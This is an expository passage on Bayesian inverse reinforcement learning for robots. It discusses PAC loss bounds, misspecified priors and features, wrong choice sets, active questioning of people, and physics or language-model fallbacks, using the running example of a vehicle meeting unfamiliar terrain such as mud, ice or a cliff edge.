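*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot can reach a chosen "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard after a limited number of demonstrations. A policy meets this standard if its loss is below ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the posterior must assign at least a 90% probability to the loss being below 0.1.

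In their method, the robot chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is at least one state where the robot's preferred action might be clearly worse than another. The expert would tend to act differently there depending on whether the robot's action is right, so a demonstration from that state provides at least a minimum amount of information on average. The robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about which actions are right, so it must eventually meet the standard. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

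4 ln(3) × A³ × (A − 1)⁴ × S² / (δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount on later rewards and β is the expert's reliability. One of the test grids had 100 cells and five actions, with β = 4 and γ = 0.9. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the formula gives a limit of about nine trillion demonstrations. In the experiment, a variant of the method met that standard within 50 demonstrations, each showing the expert's action in a single cell. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out the possibility that a robot keeps asking about uninformative places and never improves.

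The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, a known model of motion, and an expert whose choices follow the Bayesian IRL formula with a known β. The expert must also be able to give demonstrations wherever the robot requests them. A robot trained only on asphalt would therefore need someone to show it what to do at the edge of the mud.

The proof also treats the posterior as exact, although practical implementations have to approximate it. Bajgar and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) in their experiments. They also tried AVRIL, the overconfident variational method from 2021, and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

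### Does the guarantee apply on a new map?

All of these results apply only to the environment used in the calculation. Brown and Niekum's bound can cover starting points in that environment that the demonstrator never used, because the loss is averaged over all possible starting points. The PAC standard also averages over starting points in a single environment. Neither result covers a different village or a change in how the robot moves. If the bound is calculated for firm grass and the robot slides on wet grass, the robot's real loss may be higher than the bound.

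An operator who has a map of the new place and a model of motion there can keep the posterior and recalculate the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reuse their posterior in a similar way in Lavaland, but do not prove a bound on the loss on the new map. Bajgar and colleagues cite theoretical work on transferring a learned reward to an environment with different motion, but that work assumes the expert never makes mistakes.

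If the new map contains only familiar terrain, the demonstrations still support the recalculated bound. But if the map contains mud and the robot learned only about asphalt and grass, the bound for a muddy route depends on the prior for mud.

### A prior that has no room for a cliff

Suppose the robot has seen a hundred demonstrations at the fork, and on a new map it has to cross either one cell of grass or one cell of an unfamiliar surface. The mean reward is −1.85 for grass and −0.50 for the unfamiliar surface, so a robot that plans with means crosses the unfamiliar surface. Under the posterior, this is a mistake only if grass is worth −1 and the unfamiliar surface −2. The probability of that is 3.7%, which is below 5%, so the 95% bound on the loss is 0.

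If the unfamiliar surface is snow over the edge of a cliff, driving onto it might be worth −100. The true loss would be at least 98, but the lowest value the robot can assign is −2, so no candidate reward can represent the danger. Replacing −2 with −100 for this surface raises the 95% bound from 0 to 98 without any new demonstrations.

Using a different scale does not fully solve the problem. Brown and Niekum require only that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so one terrain can be any number of times worse than another. But their uniform prior makes extreme ratios unlikely. With three terrains, the prior probability that mud is bad and has at least 100 times the weight of grass is about 0.5%, which is less than the 1% that a 99% bound leaves out.

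In one of their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the rewards for mud, water and lava a uniform prior from −100 to 0, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. This prior allows for a surface bad enough to cancel the reward for the goal, but not one ten times worse. For cases without a good prior, Brown and colleagues suggest statistical methods that reduce the harm from a bad one. Robust Bayesian analysis, for example, repeats the calculation for a range of plausible priors. In the cliff example, it could give a bound between 0 and 98, from which the operator could see that the demonstrations have not settled the question.

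### A true reward that is not among the candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design (IRD) cannot be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, they say, if the terrain in Lavaland were described by its red, green and blue colour values, a linear function of those values probably could not represent what the designer wants.

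An invented calculation shows how bad the result could be. Suppose grass is pure green (0, 1, 0), a target is yellow (1, 1, 0) and lava is pure red (1, 0, 0). Yellow is the sum of red and green, so every linear reward without a constant term satisfies

reward of target = reward of lava + reward of grass

If the training evidence fixes the target at 1 and grass at −0.2, the colour features force lava to be worth 1.2, even though none of that evidence is about lava. Every remaining candidate gives lava that value, so even a worst-case planner would prefer lava to the target. If lava had its own feature, the robot would have stayed uncertain about its value.

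In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so it may interpret the push as a preference about something else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that a posterior over candidate reward functions does not solve this, because it compares the candidates with one another without checking whether any of them is right.

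One solution is to infer β together with the reward. If one of the candidate rewards explains the person's behaviour well, a high β fits. If none does, the behaviour looks almost random under every candidate, so a low β fits better and the robot learns little from the input.

Suppose a driver cares only about avoiding bumps, which the robot cannot measure, and in ten choices between asphalt and grass picks each five times. With β fixed at 1 and the weights from the three-terrain example, the robot assigns a 98% probability to asphalt and grass being equally good. If β = 0 is also allowed, with the same prior probability as β = 1, the robot assigns 80% to β = 0. The probability that the surfaces are equally good then falls to 40%, much closer to the prior of 25%.

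In a user study, Bobu and colleagues' 2018 version of the method reduced unintended learning from physical corrections. The 2020 version also covers demonstrations, but its experiments involved only motion planning with few reward features. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer set of candidates may find one that fits the person's behaviour fairly well and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. Suppose a robot has 100 irrelevant features, each equally likely to favour either route at every choice. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them matches all ten of the driver's choices, or their exact opposite, by accident. After twenty choices, the chance is 0.02%, so more varied input can help.

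### Too much trust in the driver

Fixing β too high can make a robot overconfident even if it has the right features. Suppose a driver takes asphalt nine times at the fork and strays onto grass once. With β = 1, the robot is 97% certain that asphalt is better. With β = 10, it expects a driver with any preference to make almost no mistakes, so the one slip makes it practically certain that the surfaces are equal. If the weights could take values between whole numbers, it would conclude that asphalt is better by only about 0.11 per cell. Either conclusion would make it too willing to drive over grass.

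Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. When they set the confidence parameter to 50, the bounds became tighter but often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so a value in that range could be far too high for a driver who makes occasional mistakes.

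### What else could the driver have done?

In Bayesian IRL, the robot compares the driver's route with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the robot is wrong about which alternatives the person had. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she considered the cheaper packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

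On terrain, the cause could be a locked gate that is missing from the robot's map. If the gate blocks the asphalt, the driver has to cross the grass, which provides no evidence about which surface is better. But the robot assumes that the driver rejected the asphalt. After ten such drives with β = 1, it would reach these conclusions, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Robot's assumption | Asphalt | Grass |
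|---|---|---|
| Both routes were open | −1.52 (0.64) | 0.52 (0.64) |
| Only the grass route was open | −0.50 (1.12) | −0.50 (1.12) |

The wrong assumption reverses the ranking of the two surfaces that the robot learned from unobstructed drives, and it narrows the posterior. More drives past the locked gate would make the robot more certain of the wrong ranking.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by planning with its mistaken belief instead of the belief it would have had with the right alternatives. Losses were largest when the best route was unavailable to the human and the robot's list of alternatives also left out some routes the human did have. These losses averaged 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. When the list included all of the human's routes and a better one that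 the human lacked, losses averaged 0.23, with a maximum of 1.64. The researchers therefore suggest that assuming too many alternatives is safer than assuming too few.

Many of these errors made no difference, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel out on average if the human would make the same choice from either set of alternatives, and if the human's and robot's sets are equally likely to occur the other way round. The locked gate meets neither condition, because it changes the driver's choice and only ever removes routes from the driver's set.

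### When the same mistake repeats

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of the designer implicitly assumes independent errors, and they leave systematic errors to future work. The divide-and-conquer method of Ratner and colleagues also assumes independent errors when it combines separately designed rewards.

Suppose Alice writes rewards for ten maps, and all ten favour asphalt over grass. If each reward counts as one demonstration at the fork, the probability that grass is actually better falls from 5% after the first reward to about one in two billion after the tenth. But if Alice tested all ten in the same simulator, which left out the ice that makes asphalt dangerous in winter, the last nine rewards repeat the first one's mistake, and the probability should have stayed near 5%.

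Systematic errors can also make the robot less confident than it should be. In another simulation by Freedman and colleagues, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people can take the word "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that the human had also considered a route that avoided the lava without finishing at the goal. The resulting posterior was less certain than the correct one, but the robot still lost 0.666 in true reward because it planned with the wrong mean.

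### Checks before deployment

Some wrong assumptions show up in the training data. If the driver takes a route that the robot considered impossible, the robot's list of alternatives must be incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend switching to a safe baseline policy in that case. A low inferred β is also a warning, but it could mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the driver was careless.

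An engineer can also compare the prior and posterior for each terrain. If they are the same for mud, a reassuring bound for a muddy route comes from the prior. The engineer can then repeat the calculation with other priors, values of β and sets of alternatives to see how much the result depends on them. In the cliff example, this would reveal the jump from 0 to 98.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses loss bounds to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them to choose what to ask the demonstrator next. The bound depends on the map used to calculate it. At the fork, the 95% bound is already 0 after one demonstration, so a robot that checks only this map could stop learning before anyone shows it mud. The engineer should therefore include maps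 with unfamiliar surfaces in the check.

A stricter test is to leave a known hazard out of training. For example, an engineer could remove all the drives near boggy ditches, calculate the posterior and compare its predictions with the true cost of entering a ditch. If that cost is outside the posterior's range, the prior is too narrow. Repeating the test with several hazards would show how often the bound holds for terrain missing from training. The test only covers hazards that someone has already identified, so passing it does not rule out a worse one.

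## What can a robot do besides avoiding what it does not know?

A robot that steers around mud learns nothing about mud, so it will take the same detour on the next trip. It could instead ask a person, use knowledge from outside its training data, or collect the missing evidence. Asking takes up the person's time, using outside knowledge depends on an assumption about the new terrain, and collecting evidence brings the robot closer to a possible hazard.

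### Choosing a question

A question is useful if the answer is likely to change what the robot believes. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose questions by their expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the true weights w, because people sometimes answer inconsistently. Without the second term, the robot would favour questions whose answers are a matter of chance.

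Suppose the robot in the three-terrain example has seen a hundred demonstrations at the fork. It can now ask which of two routes a person prefers, with two cells on each route and β = 1:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt or grass? | 0.06 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Grass or mud? | 0.71 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Mud or an identical stretch of mud? | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |

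The robot should ask the person whether they prefer grass or mud. If the person prefers grass, the probability that mud is worth −2 rises from 25% to 72%. If the person prefers mud, that probability falls to 14%, and the average over the worst half of the probability distribution for mud's value rises from −1.50 to −1.06.

In active IRD, the questions compare reward functions instead of routes. Mindermann and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, whose program books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights and doesn't notice the mistake because the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training. Active IRD asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore layovers. The first would pick a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but by choosing the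 second she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Ordinary IRD misses this preference because it learns only which behaviour is best in training.

The researchers tested the method with simulated designers, on flight choices and in a grid world with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Even with randomly chosen questions, offering designers small sets of reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results further. In one test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the robot considered only linear functions. Its uncertainty became small while its behaviour in new environments stayed poor, so well-chosen questions did not make up for leaving the true reward out of the candidates.

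Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, like ordinary IRD, cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

### Asking while driving cautiously

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended the questions to environments that the robot meets in use. The robot collects these environments in batches. For each batch, a computer selects a small set of reward functions, and a person picks the best one for every environment in the batch. Until the answers have narrowed the posterior, the robot plans cautiously. It scores each cell either by the worst sampled reward or by

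score = mean reward − c × variance of the reward

In 12 × 12 grid worlds, the basic version identified the true reward after 30 simulated answers, and a version with larger batches needed 10. Ordinary active IRD came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward completely.

Another test resembled the mud problem because every batch introduced features absent from all earlier ones. The robot needed about 40 answers. While it was most uncertain, cautious planning almost halved the variance of the reward along its routes. However, the reward function already included a weight for each new feature, so the robot did not have to detect that anything was new.

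Caution had a drawback here too, because the robot sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success", and it went away once almost no uncertainty about the reward remained. Subtracting the variance with c = 1 balanced caution and reaching the goal better than c = 100 or either of the worst-case settings.

Forty answers may also be a lot to ask of a real person. Liampas points out that people would struggle to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the routes it produces.

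### Indifference or missing information?

Suppose a driver passes flower beds at very different distances. She may not care about flower beds, or she may care but have been watching the kerb. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods treat such variation as indifference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) proposes a way for a robot to find these ambiguous features and ask about them.

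They give each feature its own reliability parameter βᵢ, which represents how carefully the demonstrator attended to it:

P(route | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(route)), summed over every feature i

If the flower-bed term is zero, the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the weight is zero because the demonstrator doesn't care about the flower bed, or β is zero because she wasn't paying attention.

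The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Five drives that pass a wall at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres have a variance of 0.005. If they pass the flower beds at 0.5, 3.0, 1.2, 4.0 and 2.0 metres, the variance is 1.95. To decide what counts as high variance, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record each feature's variance when it matters to the demonstrator and when it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for every possible set of neglected features. With four features, there are 16 such sets.

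The robot names the features in the most probable set, for example by telling the user "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The user then gives new demonstrations with those features in mind. When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it uses a high β for the named features and a low β for the others. It does the opposite for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The arm started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster with targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features.

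Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about. The outcome was the change in reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Request | Change in reward | Workload score |
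|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the gain was only about two percent of the scale and depended on the special weighting. Without that weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation therefore seems to help largely because it lets the robot assume which feature the person was attending to.

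The differences in workload were not significant. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

The study left out two difficulties that a field robot would face. The robot always named the right feature, and participants were never indifferent to a feature because the researchers told them that all four mattered. The experiment therefore did not test whether the robot could tell indifference from neglect.

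The variance test would also miss mud in the running example. Drives on asphalt never cross mud, so the variance in mud cells crossed is zero, which the method normally treats as a sign of careful attention. If the simulated demonstrators had no mud either, zero variance would fit equally well whether or not the real demonstrators paid attention to mud. An engineer would need a separate check for features that never varied in training, such as comparing the prior and posterior for each terrain.

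### Comparing routes instead of demonstrating again

A person who struggled to demonstrate a preference may struggle again when asked for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated movements.

The posterior that the robot learned from the demonstrations may be confidently wrong. If the inattentive driver often clipped the flower beds, the robot may conclude that flower beds are harmless, and it would then have to use its first questions to correct this mistake. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the posterior before the robot asks anything. They keep what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discard what it learned about neglected ones, and push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so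 choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about them.

In two simulated kitchen and tabletop scenes, the edited distribution gave an average of 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The abstract's figure of up to 30.8% comes from one combination after four questions.

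In a user study, another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the edited distribution and with or without an explanation naming the neglected feature. Each change significantly improved the recovered reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, but participants did not significantly prefer any condition.

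These participants reported far less physical demand than the people who had given physical demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but the difference was not significant. Answering questions about simulated movements is also safer, because nobody has to make a real robot behave badly to find out whether people object. A field robot could likewise show its operator a route through mud without driving it.

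In the user study, Merker and colleagues again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. When the robot made the list itself in simulation, it sometimes included a well-demonstrated feature, discarded what it had learned and performed worse until the answers to its questions made up for the loss. Explanations could also make learning worse after many questions. If an explanation leads people to attend only to flower beds, their answers don't show how many metres of detour they would accept to avoid one.

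Wrongly judging a feature irrelevant could be more dangerous. In both studies a language model helps decide which features are relevant, and in the May study it was told to exclude any feature whose effect on the task was unclear. A robot that excludes a feature never asks about it. With the October method, the robot also becomes fairly confident that the feature's weight is near zero. A field robot could therefore treat an unfamiliar, hazardous surface as harmless.

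### When nobody answers in time

A vehicle that travels at 4.5 metres per second and sees 40 metres ahead reaches the edge of its view in about nine seconds. An operator who needs half a minute to look at a picture and reply will be too late unless the vehicle stops. For a rover on Mars, the radio signal alone takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way.

The value of an answer depends on what the robot would do without it. Take the earlier costs of 100 for damage and 5 for a detour, and suppose the person always knows whether a surface is harmful. The robot then takes the detour only when it needs to:

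| Chance of harm | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with an answer | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 30% | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Asking the operator helps most near the break-even point of 5%, where the robot is least sure whether to cross. At 2% it would cross anyway, and at 80% it would usually need the detour. If waiting for the operator counts as a loss of 2, the robot should ask only in the two middle cases.

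The robot also needs a default action for when nobody answers, and silence should not count as permission to cross. If the robot knows a familiar detour, it can go that way and save the question for later, as in Liampas's batches. Otherwise, it has to compare the expected losses from stopping and crossing. In immediate danger, it might use a recovery behaviour that people demonstrated in advance, like the one in *SEVI*. When the operator has a map, the robot can ask about unfamiliar areas before it sets out.

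### Physics as a fallback

If nobody is available, general knowledge may narrow the possibilities. One example is *PIETRA*'s shift from a neural network to a physics model on unfamiliar terrain. Cai and colleagues weight the two predictions by the amount of evidence for each:

prediction = (n_phys × physics + n_net × network) / (n_phys + n_net)

Here "physics" and "network" are probability distributions over levels of traction. The number n_phys is small and fixed, while n_net comes from the density of the training data, as in *EVORA*, and approaches zero on unfamiliar ground. If n_phys is 10 and n_net is 990 on turf, physics contributes 1% of the prediction. If n_net falls to 1 on an unfamiliar ramp, physics contributes 91%.

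On dirt, the physics model calculates traction from the slope s under each wheel:

traction = (s_max − s) / s_max, limited to values between 0 and 1

With s_max at 30°, a wheel on flat ground gets a traction of 1 and a wheel on a 15° slope gets 0.5. If two wheels are on flat ground and two are on the slope, each value has a probability of one half, and a planner that averages the worst half of the distribution uses 0.5. For vegetation, the model uses height instead of slope. The planner also rejects routes where the predicted tilt could be too great.

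The physics model is also used during training, when the network has to stay close to it as well as match the driving data. This is meant to improve the network's predictions on terrain that differs only slightly from the training data.

The fallback is reliable only where its physics rule holds. Cai and colleagues say that other physics models would also work if their principles hold on unfamiliar terrain, but their own slope rule doesn't hold on ice. If the classifier labels flat ice as dirt, the rule predicts the same traction as for flat concrete, and the robot keeps going. *EVORA* might have gone around the ice. The same mistake would lead *PIETRA* to drive onto a dry crust over deep mud.

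### A language model's view of danger

People have written a great deal about what is dangerous, and language models have learned from it. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, use such a model as a prior for robots that move household objects. By "risk" they mean a relative score for bringing one object near another, such as a cup of water near a laptop. The score is based on the opposite quantity, which they call viability:

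viability at distance d = P(distance below d | safe, objects) × P(safe | objects)

The first factor describes the distances that people keep between objects, and comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects around other objects. The second factor, the prior, comes from ChatGPT's ratings of about 60,000 pairs of objects on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

In 16 experiments with a real robot arm, 14 people ranked the Bayesian method's movements against those of two learned robot policies and a human operator. The Bayesian method was in the top two in 196 of 224 rankings, compared with 191 for the human operator and 31 and 29 for the learned policies. This is a strong result for tabletop tasks, but the methods also planned their movements differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

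The paper describes one way in which a wrong prior can mislead the robot. If the language model gives a harmless pair a zero probability of being safe, the product is zero too, whatever the videos show. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the prior as the distance grows:

adjusted P(safe) = 1 − exp(−0.5d) × (1 − P(safe))

Here d is in metres. The arm must keep viability at 0.1 or above, so with an original prior of zero it still has to stay at least 21 centimetres away from the harmless object. If the language model makes the opposite mistake and rates a dangerous pair as completely safe, the adjusted prior is still 1, and only the distances learned from the videos keep the objects apart.

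Objects that the language model never rated can cause a similar error. The system matches each one by appearance to the nearest of 338 known categories and uses that category's rating. On terrain, a system built this way might match a thin crust over mud to dry soil and give it a reassuring score.

Demonstrations can correct a wrong prior only if it gives the true value some probability. Suppose a language model assigns a 99% probability to an unfamiliar surface being harmless, worth 1 per cell, and 1% to its being worth −2. The robot then sees a driver cross two cells of grass, known to be worth −1 each, to avoid two cells of that surface. With β = 1, the probability that the surface is bad rises to 33%, and after a second such choice to 96%. Had the prior probability been 0%, no number of demonstrations could have raised it. Engineers who use a language model as a prior should therefore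 keep some probability on every value that would matter.

### Matching new things to familiar ones

*GIFT* reuses a learned reward by treating a new object as if it were a familiar one. Amin and colleagues give a language model descriptions of a person's demonstrations alongside movements the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path, and the model infers what the person is trying to achieve. It then matches each new object either to a training object with the same role or to a "distractor" category for objects irrelevant to the task. For example, if someone has packed a paintbrush and the inferred intent is to pack art supplies, modelling clay gets the paintbrush's reward but a toothbrush does not, even though it looks more like a paintbrush.

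The researchers tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. *GIFT* improved on the next best method by about 20% in the two more complex tasks and 7% in the two simpler ones.

A language model that infers the wrong intent could assign the wrong reward to unfamiliar terrain. A driver who keeps to asphalt, for example, may want a smooth ride for fragile cargo or may want good grip. If the model infers that the driver wants a smooth ride, it could match smooth ice to asphalt and give the ice the same high reward. It would not do so if it inferred that the driver wants grip.

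Amin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from matching:

error ≤ L × Σ (1 − similarity), summed over every step of the route

L limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. But the language model supplies the similarity, which was always 0 or 1 in the experiments. If the model labels ice as equivalent to asphalt, the similarity is 1 and the calculated bound is zero. The proof assumes that equivalent things have equal rewards, which is in doubt for ice.

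The language model is also instructed to choose "distractor" when it cannot find a strong match. A paper ring may be irrelevant to someone storing valuables. But if unmatched mud counts as irrelevant and gets a weight of zero, the robot again ranks mud above grass, as it did with maximum entropy IRL.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that *GIFT* does not calibrate its confidence or abstain when uncertain. The language model already proposes three motives, so one remedy would be to match the new object under each of them. If ice counts as asphalt under one motive and as a distractor under another, the robot could treat the disagreement as uncertainty and ask which motive is right.

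### Training environments that expose unknown weights

An engineer can also look for uncertain weights before deployment and choose training environments where those weights affect the driver's route. Mindermann and colleagues suggest this as future work.

Simply adding mud to the map may not be enough. If the mud lies far from any sensible route, a driver will stay away from it whatever she thinks of it. The map has to present a choice. Suppose the robot has already seen the hundred demonstrations at the fork and the driver makes ten more choices, each between two cells of one surface and two cells of another:

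| Ten more choices | Mean for mud | Probability that mud is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt over grass | −0.50 | 25% |
| Asphalt over mud | −1.37 | 49% |
| Grass over mud | −2.00 | 99.7% |

Choosing grass over mud shows that mud is worse than even a poor surface, while choosing asphalt over mud shows only that it is worse than a very good one. The choices of grass over mud also raise the robot's estimate for grass from −1.85 to about −1.02, because mud can be clearly worse than grass only if grass is not at the bottom of the scale. If the driver had preferred mud to grass, the robot would have learned less from the same fork, so a training map should include both kinds of choice.

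The engineer still has to think of mud in advance and have access to a muddy site. A simulator can replace the site if people recognise the simulated mud and judge it as they would real mud, but it may not show how the wheels behave in real mud. For surfaces nobody thought of, Liampas's approach is useful after deployment. The robot records the unfamiliar places it meets, and engineers turn them into the next set of questions or demonstrations.

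### Probing slowly

A robot can also test a surface itself. It might put its front wheels on the mud at walking pace, compare the commanded speed with the speed it achieves, and back out if the wheels slip. Suppose that harmful surfaces cause noticeable slip in 90% of such tests and harmless ones in 10%. With the same costs as before, the robot can update the chance of harm and then choose between crossing and the detour:

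| Chance of harm before the test | After slip | After no slip | Most that the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 97% | 31% | 0 |

If the chance of harm is 80%, the robot should take the detour whatever the test shows, so the test has no value. At 30%, a test without a slip barely brings the chance of harm below 5%. The test is worth much more if the detour carries a large penalty. With a penalty of 20 and a 30% chance of harm, it would be worth about 10.

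These figures assume that the test is harmless. If one in twenty harmful surfaces traps the robot during the test, a 30% chance of harm adds an expected loss of 1.5, which exceeds the test's benefit when the detour's loss is small. Testing makes sense where the robot can reverse, such as at the edge of a lawn, but not at the edge of a cliff.

Repeating the test may add less information than it seems to. A crust over deep mud might support the front wheels five times in a row and then break under the whole vehicle. The same crust produced all five results, so they are not independent evidence. A slow test may also not predict what happens at full speed.

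If the robot tests a flower bed, it will damage some flowers without learning whether the owner minds, so it needs to ask a person.
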